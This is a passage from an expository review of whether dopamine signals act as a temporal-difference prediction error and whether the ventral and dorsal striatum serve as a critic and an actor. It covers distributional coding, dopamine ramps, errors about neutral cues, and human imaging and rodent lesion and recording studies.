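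The result is also ambiguous because time in the port could reflect an update to either the critic or the actor. The rats received sugar water and laser pulses only while they were in the port, so the bursts may have raised the estimated value of the light (the critic's update) or strengthened the habit of entering the port when the light flashes (the actor's).

### A range of predictions instead of one

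Suppose one lever always gives 5 drops of juice, and another gives 10 drops or none with equal probability. A learner with a single value estimate for each lever assigns 5 to both and cannot tell the safe lever from the risky one. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons together represent the whole range of possible rewards. They took the idea from *distributional reinforcement learning*, an artificial intelligence method that learns the probability of each possible return, not just the average.

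One way to do this is to give each neuron its own prediction and let neurons differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. If a neuron weights positive errors by a⁺ and negative errors by a⁻, its prediction V for the risky lever stops changing when the two balance:

a⁺ × ½(10 − V) = a⁻ × ½V, so V = 10a⁺ / (a⁺ + a⁻)

An optimistic neuron that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones settles at a prediction of 7.5. A neuron that weights both equally settles at 5, and a pessimistic neuron with the opposite weights settles at 2.5. All three settle at 5 for the safe lever, so the spread of predictions carries information about risk.

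This predicts that neurons will respond in opposite ways to the same reward. If the risky lever unexpectedly gives 5 drops, the optimistic neuron's firing should dip and the pessimistic neuron's should rise. Dabney and colleagues tested this with recordings from single neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice, and *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the results. The neurons differed in their reversal points, the reward size at which a dip becomes a burst, and in how heavily they weighted positive errors relative to negative ones. Neurons that weighted positive errors more heavily also had higher reversal points. Together, these two properties were enough to reconstruct the distribution of rewards. The correlation between them is the strongest part of the evidence, because random variation alone would not produce it. Recordings from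 the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, show the same correlation.

It is less clear how the errors and predictions connect. If every neuron's error trained every prediction, the predictions would converge. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* models two extremes, in which optimistic and pessimistic striatal pathways learn either from their own separate errors or from a shared one. Distributional coding also explains little about how an animal chooses. A critic could learn a distribution and train a separate actor, but the best-known distributional programs are versions of Q-learning, which has no actor.

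### Looking back from the reward

Temporal-difference learning predicts what will follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to learn what came before it. Suppose a light comes on 100 times in a session and juice follows 50 times, with no juice at other times. The light preceded every drop of juice, but juice followed the light only half the time. An animal that knows how often each event happens can calculate the second proportion from the first, since 1 × 50/100 = 0.5.

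In a model proposed by Jeong and colleagues, the animal keeps a fading memory of recent events. When something meaningful happens, the animal compares how often a cue came beforehand with how often the cue occurs overall. In this model, dopamine conveys the resulting estimate of a causal link, not a prediction error. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and reported that, in every animal, the results fitted their model and contradicted temporal-difference learning.

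Defenders of temporal-difference learning reply that such tests only rule out particular assumptions about states. In one disputed case, an experimenter gives extra drops of juice between trials without any cue, and animals respond less to the light. A backward-looking learner would respond less because many drops now have no light before them. A temporal-difference learner would too if it treats the time between trials as a state, because the free juice raises the value of that state and the light then brings less of an improvement. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, shows from the equations that for this learner the effect should disappear if the free juice has its own cue, because the time between trials then gains no value. A learner that only counts how often the light came before juice would still downgrade the light. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues published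 this experiment in mice. Dopamine responses to the original cue fell when the extra rewards had no cue and held steady when they did, which favours the temporal-difference account.

The nature of the states also matters in choice tasks. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes mice choosing between two options whose rewards switched without warning. A simple learning model gradually lowers its estimate of the previously better option, while a model that accounts for switches can infer one from a few missed rewards and immediately raise its estimate of the other option. Models that accounted for switches better fitted both the mice's choices and their dopamine signals. The signal still looked like a prediction error, but one based on the mouse's beliefs about which option was currently better, which it could not observe directly.

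This flexibility is a weakness, because temporal-difference learning can fit almost anything if modellers can choose the states after seeing the data. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier objection that states fixed in advance would have to contain information that the animal can only gain by learning. A full reply would need to show how an animal learns both the states and their values.

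### Dopamine that rises towards an expected reward

In 2013, Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum of rats rose steadily as the rats ran through a maze to a reward they knew was there. As *Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) describes, dopamine reached about the same peak in long mazes as in short ones, rose higher for larger rewards, and followed the rat's distance from the goal even when it paused on the way. A prediction error should not rise steadily during a familiar run, because nothing in the run is surprising.

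The standard theory can produce a ramp if the animal's value estimates have the wrong shape. With γ = 0.9, the true values of three successive places before a reward of 1 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error at each step is zero. Suppose the brain exaggerates closeness to the goal, so that its estimates are the squares of these values, about 0.66, 0.81 and 1. The errors are then 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.07 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = 0.09, so the signal ramps up. Samuel Gershman proposed this type of explanation in 2014. Ordinary learning would correct the estimates and flatten the ramp, so something must keep distorting them. Later proposals for the cause include forgetting and uncertainty about position, which the animal keeps reducing as it sees where it is.

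Lloyd and Dayan offer a different explanation for the briefer rises just before a rat presses a lever. The critic may have no information about when the actor will press. Each press would then produce a small positive prediction error because it brings the reward closer, and dopamine averaged over many trials would rise towards the press. They also consider that dopamine might speed up decisions or reflect how vigorously the animal should act.

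Floeder and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce a dopamine ramp. Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed steadily. In the changing version, the pitch indicated how close the reward was. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped only when both the tone changed and the gaps were short. The ramps appeared on the first day of that arrangement and vanished on the first day after it ended. Within a session, ramps tended to be weaker after longer gaps. When the mice ran along a virtual corridor for sugar water, ramps again appeared only with short gaps.

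Floeder and colleagues had predicted this from the backward-looking model, in which animals keep shorter memories when events are frequent. The successful prediction supports the model, and explanations based on distorted value estimates do not by themselves account for the effect of the gap between trials. However, ramps in some maze experiments weaken with practice, which the backward-looking model does not predict without further assumptions. The ramps in mazes, before lever presses and during tones may also have different causes.

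### Errors about cues with no value

Most of the recordings so far come from tasks with a reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned about cues that led to no reward. The rats heard or saw neutral cues in fixed pairs, with A before B and C before D. At first, every cue produced a peak of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and in the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the dorsal striatum. The peaks shrank as the cues became familiar, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those for A and C.

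Fading novelty cannot explain the difference. When Costa and colleagues reversed the pairs for a second group of rats, so that B came before A and D before C, the accumbens response to B and D returned at once. The rats could also use what they had learned about the pairs. After the experimenters paired B with food, rats with a normally working orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, went to the food port more for A than for C, although food had never followed either one.

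The dopamine signal seems to depend on *which* cue the rat expected, and a single estimate of future reward does not contain that information. Reward prediction errors could explain the first two results without any special signal for neutral events, if rats find any cue slightly rewarding. A would come to predict the small reward of B, and the error at B would fall to zero. When B later appeared first, it would be a surprise again. Costa and colleagues also exchanged the partners in a third group, so that A came before D and C before B. If B and D are equally rewarding, D is worth exactly what the rat had learned to expect after A, so the error should stay at zero, but the dopamine response returned.

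Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, regard learning without reinforcement as one of the strongest challenges to the standard theory. Costa also led the experiment, so this assessment is not independent. They think an extended temporal-difference model can explain ramps and errors about particular kinds of reward, for instance by learning several values in parallel. Explaining errors about neutral cues requires a learner that predicts events as well as rewards. In such a learner, dopamine would still signal prediction errors, but a critic's value function would explain only some of them.

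### Different signals in different places

In the simplest actor-critic model, the whole striatum receives the same reward prediction error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, reward prediction errors are clearest in dopamine neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, but many other dopamine neurons behave differently.

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) compared two parts of the dorsal striatum. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and 30 learned the task. Some mice used the patterns on both sides, while others learned to use only one side, which can be just as accurate. For instance, a mouse could make one choice when it saw a pattern on the left and the opposite choice when it saw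 nothing there.

In mice that had learned to use the pattern on only one side of the screen, dopamine in the outer, dorsolateral part of the striatum rose only for that pattern. After the other pattern, water still produced a large response, as if it were unexpected. A prediction error based on everything the animal could know would treat the two sides alike, since for these mice an empty left half of the screen predicts water just as well as a pattern there. The signal resembled a prediction error calculated from only some of the relevant information. In the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine hardly responded to water even at the start of training, when an ordinary error signal should have been largest.

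These findings complicate the idea that a single δ trains a ventral critic and a dorsal actor. The two regions might still follow the same rule with different inputs or settings. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay*, for example, explains regional differences by letting learned values fade at different rates. But a recording in the ventral striatum does not show which error reaches the dorsal striatum.

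Some of the dopamine signal may be unrelated to learning. Cesarano cites recordings published in 2025 by Bakhurin and colleagues, who interpret them as evidence that dopamine reflects how mice are performing at that moment. A mouse that expects juice may lean towards the spout when the cue comes and relax when the juice fails to arrive. A signal that controlled the vigour of these movements would rise and fall at much the same times as a prediction error, so experimenters have to measure the movements to distinguish the two.

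Vigour cannot be the whole explanation. Steinberg's rats behaved differently a day after stimulation, with the laser off, so the dopamine bursts must have had a lasting effect. In Liebana's mice, dopamine signals in the dorsolateral striatum barely changed with wheel movements. More plausibly, dopamine both drives learning and regulates movement, perhaps through different groups of neurons. This dual role would make any single recording harder to interpret.

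### Why the error does not identify the algorithm

Suppose that all these objections have answers and dopamine does signal a temporal-difference error. That would still not show that the brain has a critic and an actor. Lloyd and Dayan call the actor-critic "just one of a number of TD-based suggestions". Q-learning has no separate actor but also learns from an error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

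A close relative called SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the learner actually takes next:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The monkey experiment had one light and one useful action, so V and Q are practically the same. All three errors give a burst at the light, no response to expected juice and a dip when the juice is missing, so researchers could not have distinguished these algorithms using the 1997 recordings. Cesarano notes that replacing an actor-critic with SARSA leads to the same qualitative conclusions about reinforcement.

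The coin-tossing rat in the T-maze chooses between unequal options. Once it has learned the correct values for the junction, V is 0.45, Q(east) is 0.9 and Q(west) is 0. An experimenter then places the rat at the junction without warning and measures the prediction error twice, first when it arrives there and again when it enters an arm.

| Learner | At the junction, about to turn east | At the junction, about to turn west | On entering the east arm | On entering the west arm |
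|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| SARSA | +0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q-learning | +0.81 | +0.81 | 0 | 0 |

In the actor-critic, the first error reflects the average value of being at the junction, whichever way the rat is about to turn. In SARSA it reflects the value of the chosen turn, and in Q-learning it reflects the value of the better turn. When the rat enters an arm, only the actor-critic produces an error, because its critic predicted the average value of the two turns and the rat has now made one of them. SARSA and Q-learning had already predicted the value of that turn.

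The measurement works best in animals that often choose the worse option. For the practised rat, which turns east nine times in ten, entering the east arm would produce an error of only 0.09. The experimenter also has to separate the two moments in time. In Lloyd and Dayan's model, dopamine concentration peaks 0.7 seconds after an error and then fades gradually, so if the animal chose quickly, the signals from the two errors would overlap. Recording the firing of the neurons gives better timing.

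Researchers have made the first of these measurements, with conflicting results. In 2006, Genela Morris and colleagues found that dopamine responses in monkeys followed the value of the option they were about to choose, as in SARSA. In 2007, Matthew Roesch and colleagues found that responses in rats at first followed the value of the better option, even when the rat then chose the other, as in Q-learning. Neither result matches the actor-critic row. But an actor-critic could produce the monkey result if the animal had already decided when the neurons fired, because "at the junction and about to turn east" would then be a separate state with a value of 0.9.

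*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of an error also depends on the neurons that receive it. One class of neurons in the dorsal striatum promotes actions, and its active inputs grow stronger after a rise in dopamine. Another class suppresses actions, and its active inputs grow stronger after a dip. Many models assume that when an animal chooses an action, the neurons that promote it are active together with those that suppress the alternatives. If the action then turns out badly, the dip strengthens the suppression of the alternatives, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat its mistake. In simulations, such a system failed to learn from punishment alone. A system with the same error calculation succeeded when the neurons promoting the chosen action and those suppressing it were active together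 after each choice. Lindsey and colleagues also found this pattern in recordings.

Even a clear actor-critic pattern at the junction would not show that the brain learns V separately from its policy. A learner that stores only action values can calculate V by averaging them, weighted by how often it takes each action, and use the result in its error. That error would look like a critic's even though no separate component had learned V. To test whether the brain stores value estimates and policy separately, experimenters have to examine the regions that might store them and disrupt one while leaving the other intact.

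## Whether the ventral striatum evaluates and the dorsal striatum acts

### Two maps of the striatum

An experimenter has to know where the critic and the actor are to disrupt the critic while sparing the actor. Theorists have proposed two different ways of dividing the striatum between the critic and the actor.

Throughout the striatum, small patches of tissue called **striosomes** differ in chemistry and connections from the **matrix** around them. In the older map, which Houk, Adams and Barto proposed in 1995, the striosomes are the critic and the matrix is the actor. *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia* (Joel, Niv and Ruppin, 2002) describes how this circuit would calculate the reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), by having dopamine neurons add three inputs, one for each term.

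| Term | Proposed input to the dopamine neurons |
|---|---|
| r | Excitation from the lateral hypothalamus when a reward arrives |
| γV(s′) | Brief excitation from the striosomes, by way of the subthalamic nucleus |
| −V(s) | Prolonged inhibition directly from the striosomes |

Suppose a monkey has learned that a light predicts juice. The light makes striosomal neurons fire, which briefly excites dopamine neurons, producing a burst of activity, and inhibits them for longer. This inhibition cancels the signal from the hypothalamus when the juice arrives, so the dopamine neurons do not respond. The circuit does not explain why dopamine activity dips when expected juice fails to come, because the inhibition is slow and steady and nothing marks when the juice was due. Later models added neurons that fire at, or until, particular delays after the light.

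The newer map puts the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum. In the version in *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008), cortical connections onto the ventral striatum store the values of states, and those onto the outer, dorsolateral striatum store the policy. Dopamine from the ventral tegmental area adjusts the ventral connections, and dopamine from the substantia nigra adjusts the dorsolateral ones. The inner, dorsomedial striatum is not the actor in this scheme. It seems to support choices that depend on which outcome the animal expects, which a critic's single number does not specify.

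Lesion, drug and imaging studies link the ventral striatum to the anticipation of reward and the dorsolateral striatum to habits. Recordings from single neurons are less helpful because, as Takahashi and colleagues concede, researchers have found striatal neurons that respond to practically every event in a task. Finding value-coding neurons in a region therefore does not show that the region is the critic. A useful experiment has to compare regions during the same task, or show what happens when one stops working.

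### Which map the wiring supports

Joel and colleagues checked the striosome circuit against the known anatomy and found that most of its connections were missing or in the wrong place. In rats, striosomes in the dorsal striatum connect directly to only a small group of dopamine neurons. In primates, some dorsal striatal neurons may have similar connections, but nobody had shown that those neurons were in striosomes. The problem with the excitatory route was worse, because the striatal neurons that influence the subthalamic nucleus are in the matrix, which is supposed to be the actor.

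Another objection applies to any group of striatal neurons that might supply both predictions. Such neurons would inhibit dopamine neurons through one direct connection but excite them through a chain of at least two inhibitory connections, so the inhibition should arrive first. The dopamine neurons would then receive the old prediction minus the new one, and their firing would dip at the light when it should rise. Joel and colleagues suggest that both signals might come from the prefrontal cortex, where some neurons stay active while an animal waits for a reward. These neurons could excite dopamine neurons directly and inhibit them slightly later through the ventral striatum. The prediction would then start in the cortex, and the ventral striatum would only relay the part to be subtracted.

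The connections between the striatum and the dopamine neurons are also lopsided. The ventral striatum sends fibres to most of the dopamine system but receives them from only a small part of it, while the motor part of the dorsal striatum does the reverse. This rules out the earlier circuits, in which the critic and the dopamine neurons connect in both directions, but it fits the ventral map. A critic has to influence the errors that train the actor as well as its own, so it should send output to more dopamine neurons than it receives its training signal from. Takahashi and colleagues make this argument and cite the 2002 paper in support of a ventral critic. That paper says only that the ventral striatum may be part of the mechanism behind the dopamine signal.

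Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, still defend the striosome map and apply it to the whole striatum, so that the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral parts each have a striosomal critic and a matrix actor. They point out that only striosomes have strong direct connections to the dopamine neurons, and that recorded signals of expected outcomes are stronger in striosomes than in the matrix. The ventral striatum also has a higher ratio of striosomes to matrix than the dorsal striatum. Experimenters comparing the two regions might therefore find more critic-like activity in the ventral striatum even if both regions contained a critic and an actor.

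They add that an animal benefits from having several critics. Suppose the goal is a meal worth 1, and the best available strategy for getting it works only half the time. The strategy is then worth 0.5. An animal that kept a single estimate could not tell whether a low value was due to the strategy or the meal.

There is less evidence for the actor half of this map. Koszeghy and Passecker know of no experiment that isolates what the matrix contributes to action. They argue that most of the action-related neurons recorded in the dorsal striatum probably belong to the matrix, because it makes up 80% to 85% of that region. That is likely, but it does not show that striosomal neurons behave differently. In the 1995 circuit, the direct connection from striosomes to dopamine neurons is inhibitory, so it cannot produce their burst of firing at the light.

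### Learning with and without a choice

Brain scans of people are too coarse to separate striosomes from matrix, but they can compare the ventral and dorsal striatum. In *Dissociable Roles*, O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, to scan people as they learned which actions brought rewards. A matched control task had the same reward predictions but no choices. A critic has something to learn in both tasks, but an actor has something to learn only in the first.

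The researchers used a reinforcement learning model to calculate a prediction error for each moment, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. They concluded that the ventral striatum corresponds to the critic and the dorsal striatum to the actor, but called the two contributions only "partly dissociable". Later studies have mostly agreed that activity in the ventral striatum tracks prediction errors whether or not people make a choice, while activity in the dorsal striatum does so mainly when they choose.

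This pattern fits an actor-critic, but it would also appear if the dorsal striatum learned the values of actions instead of a policy, because without actions there would be no action values to learn.

Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update*, distinguished these possibilities by showing people what the option they turned down would have paid. Suppose a player chooses the left of two slot machines and wins 1. If a learner keeps a separate value for each machine, its error for the left machine is 1 − Q(left), whatever the right machine would have paid. A learner that keeps only a preference for one machine over the other can use the difference between the two payments, which is 1 if the right machine would have paid nothing and 0 if it would have paid 1.

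Activity in the striatum followed the second pattern. It changed in opposite directions with the reward people received and the reward they missed, and it did not depend on how much reward they expected. Half the difference between the two payments equals the payment received minus the average of the two. That average does not depend on which machine the person chose, so it is a legitimate baseline, and an actor could learn from this signal without a critic. The result is good evidence that the striatum can update a policy directly. But it may not extend to ordinary learning, because animals and people seldom find out what the other option would have given them, and a critic's estimate is most useful when they do not.

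In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) designed a task to separate prediction errors about states from those about actions. On some trials, a person saw a picture and chose left or right, and the choice affected which of two other pictures was likely to come next. On other trials, the person had no choice, and the computer moved them on to one of the same two pictures. The second picture determined the chance of winning money.

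For example, the two second-stage pictures might be worth 0.7 and 0.3, and the better first-stage choice might lead to the 0.7 picture three times in four and the worse choice once in four. The choices would then be worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the first-stage state would be worth 0.5 to someone who chooses at random. If the better choice leads to the 0.7 picture, the error is 0.2 relative to the state's value and 0.1 relative to the action's value. Over many trials, the two kinds of error differ enough that researchers can look for each in the scans.

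Colas and colleagues scanned 39 people. Twenty of them clearly learned the task, choosing correctly 71% of the time on average. Another 15 did only slightly better than chance, at 53%. The analysis left out the remaining four, whose choices showed no sensitivity to the outcomes.

The researchers had expected state errors in the ventral striatum and action errors in the dorsal striatum. Across the 35 people they analysed, both kinds of error appeared in the ventral striatum. In the 20 good learners, state errors also appeared in the substantia nigra and in the caudate nucleus, which is part of the dorsal striatum. An area of action errors extended from the ventral into the dorsal striatum, but narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.064). State errors in the dorsal striatum are consistent with an actor-critic, since the critic's error trains the actor. Action errors in the ventral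 striatum are harder to explain, because a pure critic does not store values for actions.

Colas and colleagues conclude that an actor-critic and a system for learning action values work in parallel. This conclusion depends partly on the model they fitted to each person's choices, because the scans measured changes in blood oxygen and the prediction errors came from the model. The best of the 22 models they compared was a hybrid of the two systems, but after a penalty for its extra parameters, it fitted the choices only marginally better than plain Q-learning. The evidence for a critic therefore comes almost entirely from the scans, and even there, a direct comparison found no significant difference in how strongly the dopamine regions of the midbrain followed the two kinds of error.

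### Silencing one region at a time

*Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the ventral striatum evaluates and the dorsal striatum acts. Rats in a Y-shaped maze had to choose the arm with the odour that marked food. They had three training sessions of 20 trials each and then a test session. The experimenters injected one of two drugs into the ventral or dorsal striatum before particular sessions. Muscimol temporarily silences neurons, while AP-5 lets them fire but blocks one of the main ways their connections change during learning.

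If the ventral striatum is only a critic and the dorsal striatum is the actor, the learning rules require the actor to learn, so blocking change in the dorsal striatum should prevent learning. The ventral striatum should matter only during training, and less when food follows the choice almost at once. The table compares these predictions with the experimental results.

| Treatment | Expected from a simple actor-critic | Result |
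|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum silenced in training | Somewhat slower learning | Poor choices at test, without the drug |
| Change blocked in ventral striatum in training | Somewhat slower learning | Poor choices at test, without the drug |
| Ventral striatum silenced at test only | No effect | Mild impairment |
| Dorsal striatum silenced in training | No learning | Near-chance choices in training, but 83% correct at test without the drug |
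| Change blocked in dorsal striatum in training | No learning | No effect |
| Dorsal striatum silenced at test only | Severe impairment | Mild impairment |

Rats whose dorsal striatum was silenced with muscimol chose correctly on only 54% of trials in their last training session, as if they had learned nothing. In the next session, without the drug, they were right on 87% of the first five trials, the same as the control rats, so they cannot have learned the task during that session. Another group received muscimol in the dorsal striatum before all four training sessions and never improved, then scored 79% in a fifth session without it. These rats had learned which odour to follow while the dorsal striatum, the supposed actor, was silenced.

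Atallah and colleagues conclude that the dorsal striatum carries out learned choices but does not learn them. They call the ventral striatum a "director" because it learns what the task requires and guides the dorsal striatum during performance. Unlike a critic, the ventral striatum does not train the dorsal striatum, and they assign the critic's role to the dopamine neurons. The guidance might run through the orbitofrontal cortex or the substantia nigra.

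A ventral critic could still explain these results if the rats had only learned the value of each odour and then walked towards the better one. To test this, the experimenters placed other rats directly in the goal boxes, with food beside one odour and none beside the other. Some of these rats then stayed longer in a box that smelled of the food odour, which showed that they had learned the odours' values. Knowing these values was not enough for others to choose correctly in the maze, where their first choices between the arms were no better than those of rats that had trained with different odours (55% against 50% correct).

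The groups had only 5 to 11 rats, and the claim that the dorsal striatum does not learn depends partly on a drug, AP-5, having no effect on learning. AP-5 slowed the rats' responses, so the dose was not too weak to act. However, the drug leaves other forms of learning-related change intact, and it was injected into the middle of the dorsal striatum, so it probably affected both the inner and outer parts. Silencing the dorsal striatum did little harm once the rats had practised the task. Atallah and colleagues suggest that the cortex had taken over the habit by then, which would mean the trained policy was no longer in the striatum.

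### Cocaine and the damaged critic

Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2007) recorded from neurons in both regions in rats, some of which had received repeated doses of cocaine one to three months earlier. After one odour, a rat could respond to get sugar water, but after another it had to hold back to avoid bitter quinine. Once the rat had learned this, the experimenters switched which odour signalled which outcome.

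In rats without cocaine, neurons in the core of the nucleus accumbens began to respond differently to the odours before the rats chose accurately. Neurons in the dorsolateral striatum did so later, as accuracy improved. This order fits the idea that a ventral critic trains a dorsal actor. In the cocaine-treated rats, the accumbens neurons as a group did not respond differently to the odours at any stage, while those in the dorsolateral striatum responded slightly more strongly than normal. These rats learned new pairs of odours as well as the others did but mastered fewer of the swaps. The researchers suggested that cocaine shifts control from the ventral to the dorsolateral striatum and so makes behaviour habitual.

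In 2008, Takahashi and colleagues added an interpretation of these measurements in which the critic is damaged, and they gave two versions of it. In the first, the critic gives every state the same value, so the two value terms in the error cancel (their equation has no discount), leaving δ = r. In the earlier two-step example, the action in s₀ would then never grow stronger, because the reward always comes one step too late. The odour task has only one step, so the actor can still learn it.

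This version could also explain why the rat has trouble when the odours swap meanings. With a working critic, the error shrinks and the preference for the action levels off, but with a flat critic, the error stays at 1 and the preference keeps growing, by 0.5 per episode with the step size from that example. The rat therefore has a stronger preference to unlearn after the swap.

In the second version, cocaine damages the error signal itself. Neither the critic nor the actor could then learn from it, so some other system would have to train the dorsolateral striatum. Recordings from dopamine neurons could distinguish the two versions, since the neurons should respond mainly to immediate rewards in the first and give no useful signal in the second. A task requiring several actions in a row would test whether the actor depends on the critic at all.

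Neither version explains an earlier finding that Takahashi and colleagues themselves report. Removing the basolateral amygdala, a region outside the striatum, restored normal performance on swaps in cocaine-treated rats. If a missing critic had caused the problem, removing another structure should not have fixed it. The accumbens neurons in normal rats also fired most for the odour that predicted quinine. A critic would give that odour the lower value, so these neurons must either fire more for lower values or signal how much an outcome matters, good or bad. The recordings fit the ventral map, but they could not easily have shown it to be wrong.

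### Mice that worked for dopamine

*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a preprint by Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), provides the most detailed comparison of value signals across the striatum. Mice turned a wheel left or right to earn laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area instead of food or drink. One direction led to a tone on 70% of trials and the other on 10%, and these probabilities swapped without warning after a few dozen trials. After the tone, the mouse could lick a dry spout to receive a one-second burst of stimulation. On the remaining trials, it heard white noise and received no stimulation.

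The researchers recorded 5,109 neurons from the striatum of 8 mice. They fitted a Q-learning model to the mice's choices, used it to calculate the value of each turn on every trial, and tested which neurons' firing depended on these values. Firing depended on value in 27.3% of neurons in the caudoputamen's middle section, midway between front and back, but in only 13.6% of neurons in the nucleus accumbens. Accumbens neurons fired faster on average, which should have made a dependence on value easier to detect there. The caudoputamen also gave better results when the researchers estimated the values from the combined activity of 20 neurons at a time.

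If the ventral striatum evaluates and the dorsal striatum acts, the accumbens should carry the state value, which here is a running average of recent rewards, and the caudoputamen should carry the difference between the values of the two turns. The caudoputamen did carry the difference, as predicted. But it also carried the state value, and the accumbens had a smaller share of neurons for state value than any other part of the striatum, which counts against this division. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues considered whether accumbens neurons might average over more trials than the model assumed. They repeated the analysis with learning rates from 0 to 1, and the caudoputamen had the stronger signals across that range.

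Within the middle section of the caudoputamen, signals for state value were stronger towards the lower, inner side, and signals for the difference between the turns were stronger towards the upper, outer side. The difference signal was strongest in places that receive many fibres from the motor cortex (a correlation of 0.72 across subdivisions). The state value signal followed the fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex, though more loosely (0.32). Evaluation and choice are therefore centred in different places from ventral to dorsal, as the two-part map predicts, but they overlap and both lie within the supposed actor.

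Pan-Vazquez and colleagues could not tell from the mice's choices which learning rule the mice used. They fitted REINFORCE, an actor-critic and two versions of Q-learning, and all fitted about equally well. Suppose a mouse with no initial preference turns right twice and hears the tone both times. With the fitted average learning rate of 0.24 and a suitable scale, a Q-learning model raises the probability of another right turn from 50% to 67% and then to 78%. An actor-critic with the same learning rate for its critic can raise it from 50% to 67% and then to 75%. Each model has other adjustable settings that can make up for such a small difference. When the researchers simulated choices with one model and fitted all of them to the result, the model that had generated the choices did not fit clearly better than the others. They had designed the task to keep mice adjusting their choices, not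 to distinguish the models.

A neuron whose firing tracks the value of right minus the value of left in a Q-learning model would also track an actor's preference for right over left, because the two rise and fall together. The "value" signals on the outer side of the caudoputamen may therefore represent a policy. The state value signals are less ambiguous, since an actor can work without storing the average reward.

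In this task, 55.9% of accumbens neurons responded to the tone, and the mice worked more for the tone than for the stimulation. They sometimes did not lick to collect the stimulation, and afterwards they were just as likely to repeat the turn as when they had collected it. Another group received the stimulation automatically after a successful turn, and their performance collapsed when the experimenters removed the tone but kept the stimulation.

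Pan-Vazquez and colleagues propose that dopamine first makes the tone valuable, perhaps in the accumbens, and that the tone then trains action values in the caudoputamen. They present this as departing from the traditional actor-critic model, because the state value is not where that model puts it and does not help to train the actions. The proposal is still close to the original idea in one respect, since a critic that had learned to value the tone would produce a positive error when the tone sounded, and that error would strengthen the turn that led to it. The tone's value hardly changed from trial to trial, so an analysis of changing values would have missed a critic that stored it. The accumbens may well evaluate cues even though it carries little information about recent success.

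Stimulating the ventral tegmental area also leaves out part of the normal reward signal. Food and drink excite neurons in the substantia nigra too, which send dopamine directly to the caudoputamen, so natural rewards may train actions without a tone. The mice had also learned to turn the wheel for sugar water before the laser replaced it. The stimulation was enough to update value signals, but these may have formed during the earlier training.

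### A gradient with several loops

The ventral striatum can look more like a critic when the reward is natural. Koszeghy and Passecker describe recordings from rats that chose between two holes. Ventral neurons were most active at the start of a trial and reflected the state value. Dorsomedial neurons reflected the values of the two actions while the rat was choosing, and dorsolateral neurons signalled left or right just before the movement. The ventral finding conflicts with the mouse results on how strongly the ventral striatum represents state value. In both experiments, signals nearer the dorsolateral end of the striatum were more closely tied to movement.

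The mouse results also fit poorly with the idea that striosomes are the critic throughout the striatum. If they were, the ventral striatum should have had the most neurons encoding state value, assuming it has the highest proportion of striosomes, but it had the fewest. This evidence is indirect because Pan-Vazquez and colleagues sorted neurons by location and did not separate striosomes from matrix.

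The recordings best fit a gradient from evaluation in the ventral striatum to action in the dorsal striatum. Action errors appear in the human ventral striatum, state value appears in the mouse caudoputamen, and rats need their ventral striatum to perform a task they have already learned, all of which count against a sharp boundary. The gradient probably reflects the cortical inputs, which shift gradually from areas involved in outcomes to areas involved in movement.

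Several parallel loops could produce such a gradient. Koszeghy and Passecker propose that a ventral loop selects goals, a dorsomedial loop selects strategies and a dorsolateral loop selects actions. As evidence for the ventral loop's role, they cite two patients who received electrical stimulation there as a treatment for depression. Within a minute, one decided to visit Cologne Cathedral and the other wanted to take up bowling again. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but Atallah's director would fit a region that selects goals better than it fits a critic. Takahashi and colleagues also allow for several actors: a dorsolateral one for habits, a dorsomedial one for choices based on expected outcomes, and perhaps a third for automatic approach and withdrawal. They are less sure whether the critic divides in the same way.

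The loops have good anatomical support, but the claim that each contains its own critic and actor does not yet. The dorsolateral striatum is clearly linked to action, but it is uncertain whether it learns its policy from a critic's error or from something else. The ventral striatum probably helps to evaluate cues, but it also seems to guide behaviour directly, so silencing it would remove more than a critic.

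## Learning actions without a learned value estimate

### Preferences without values

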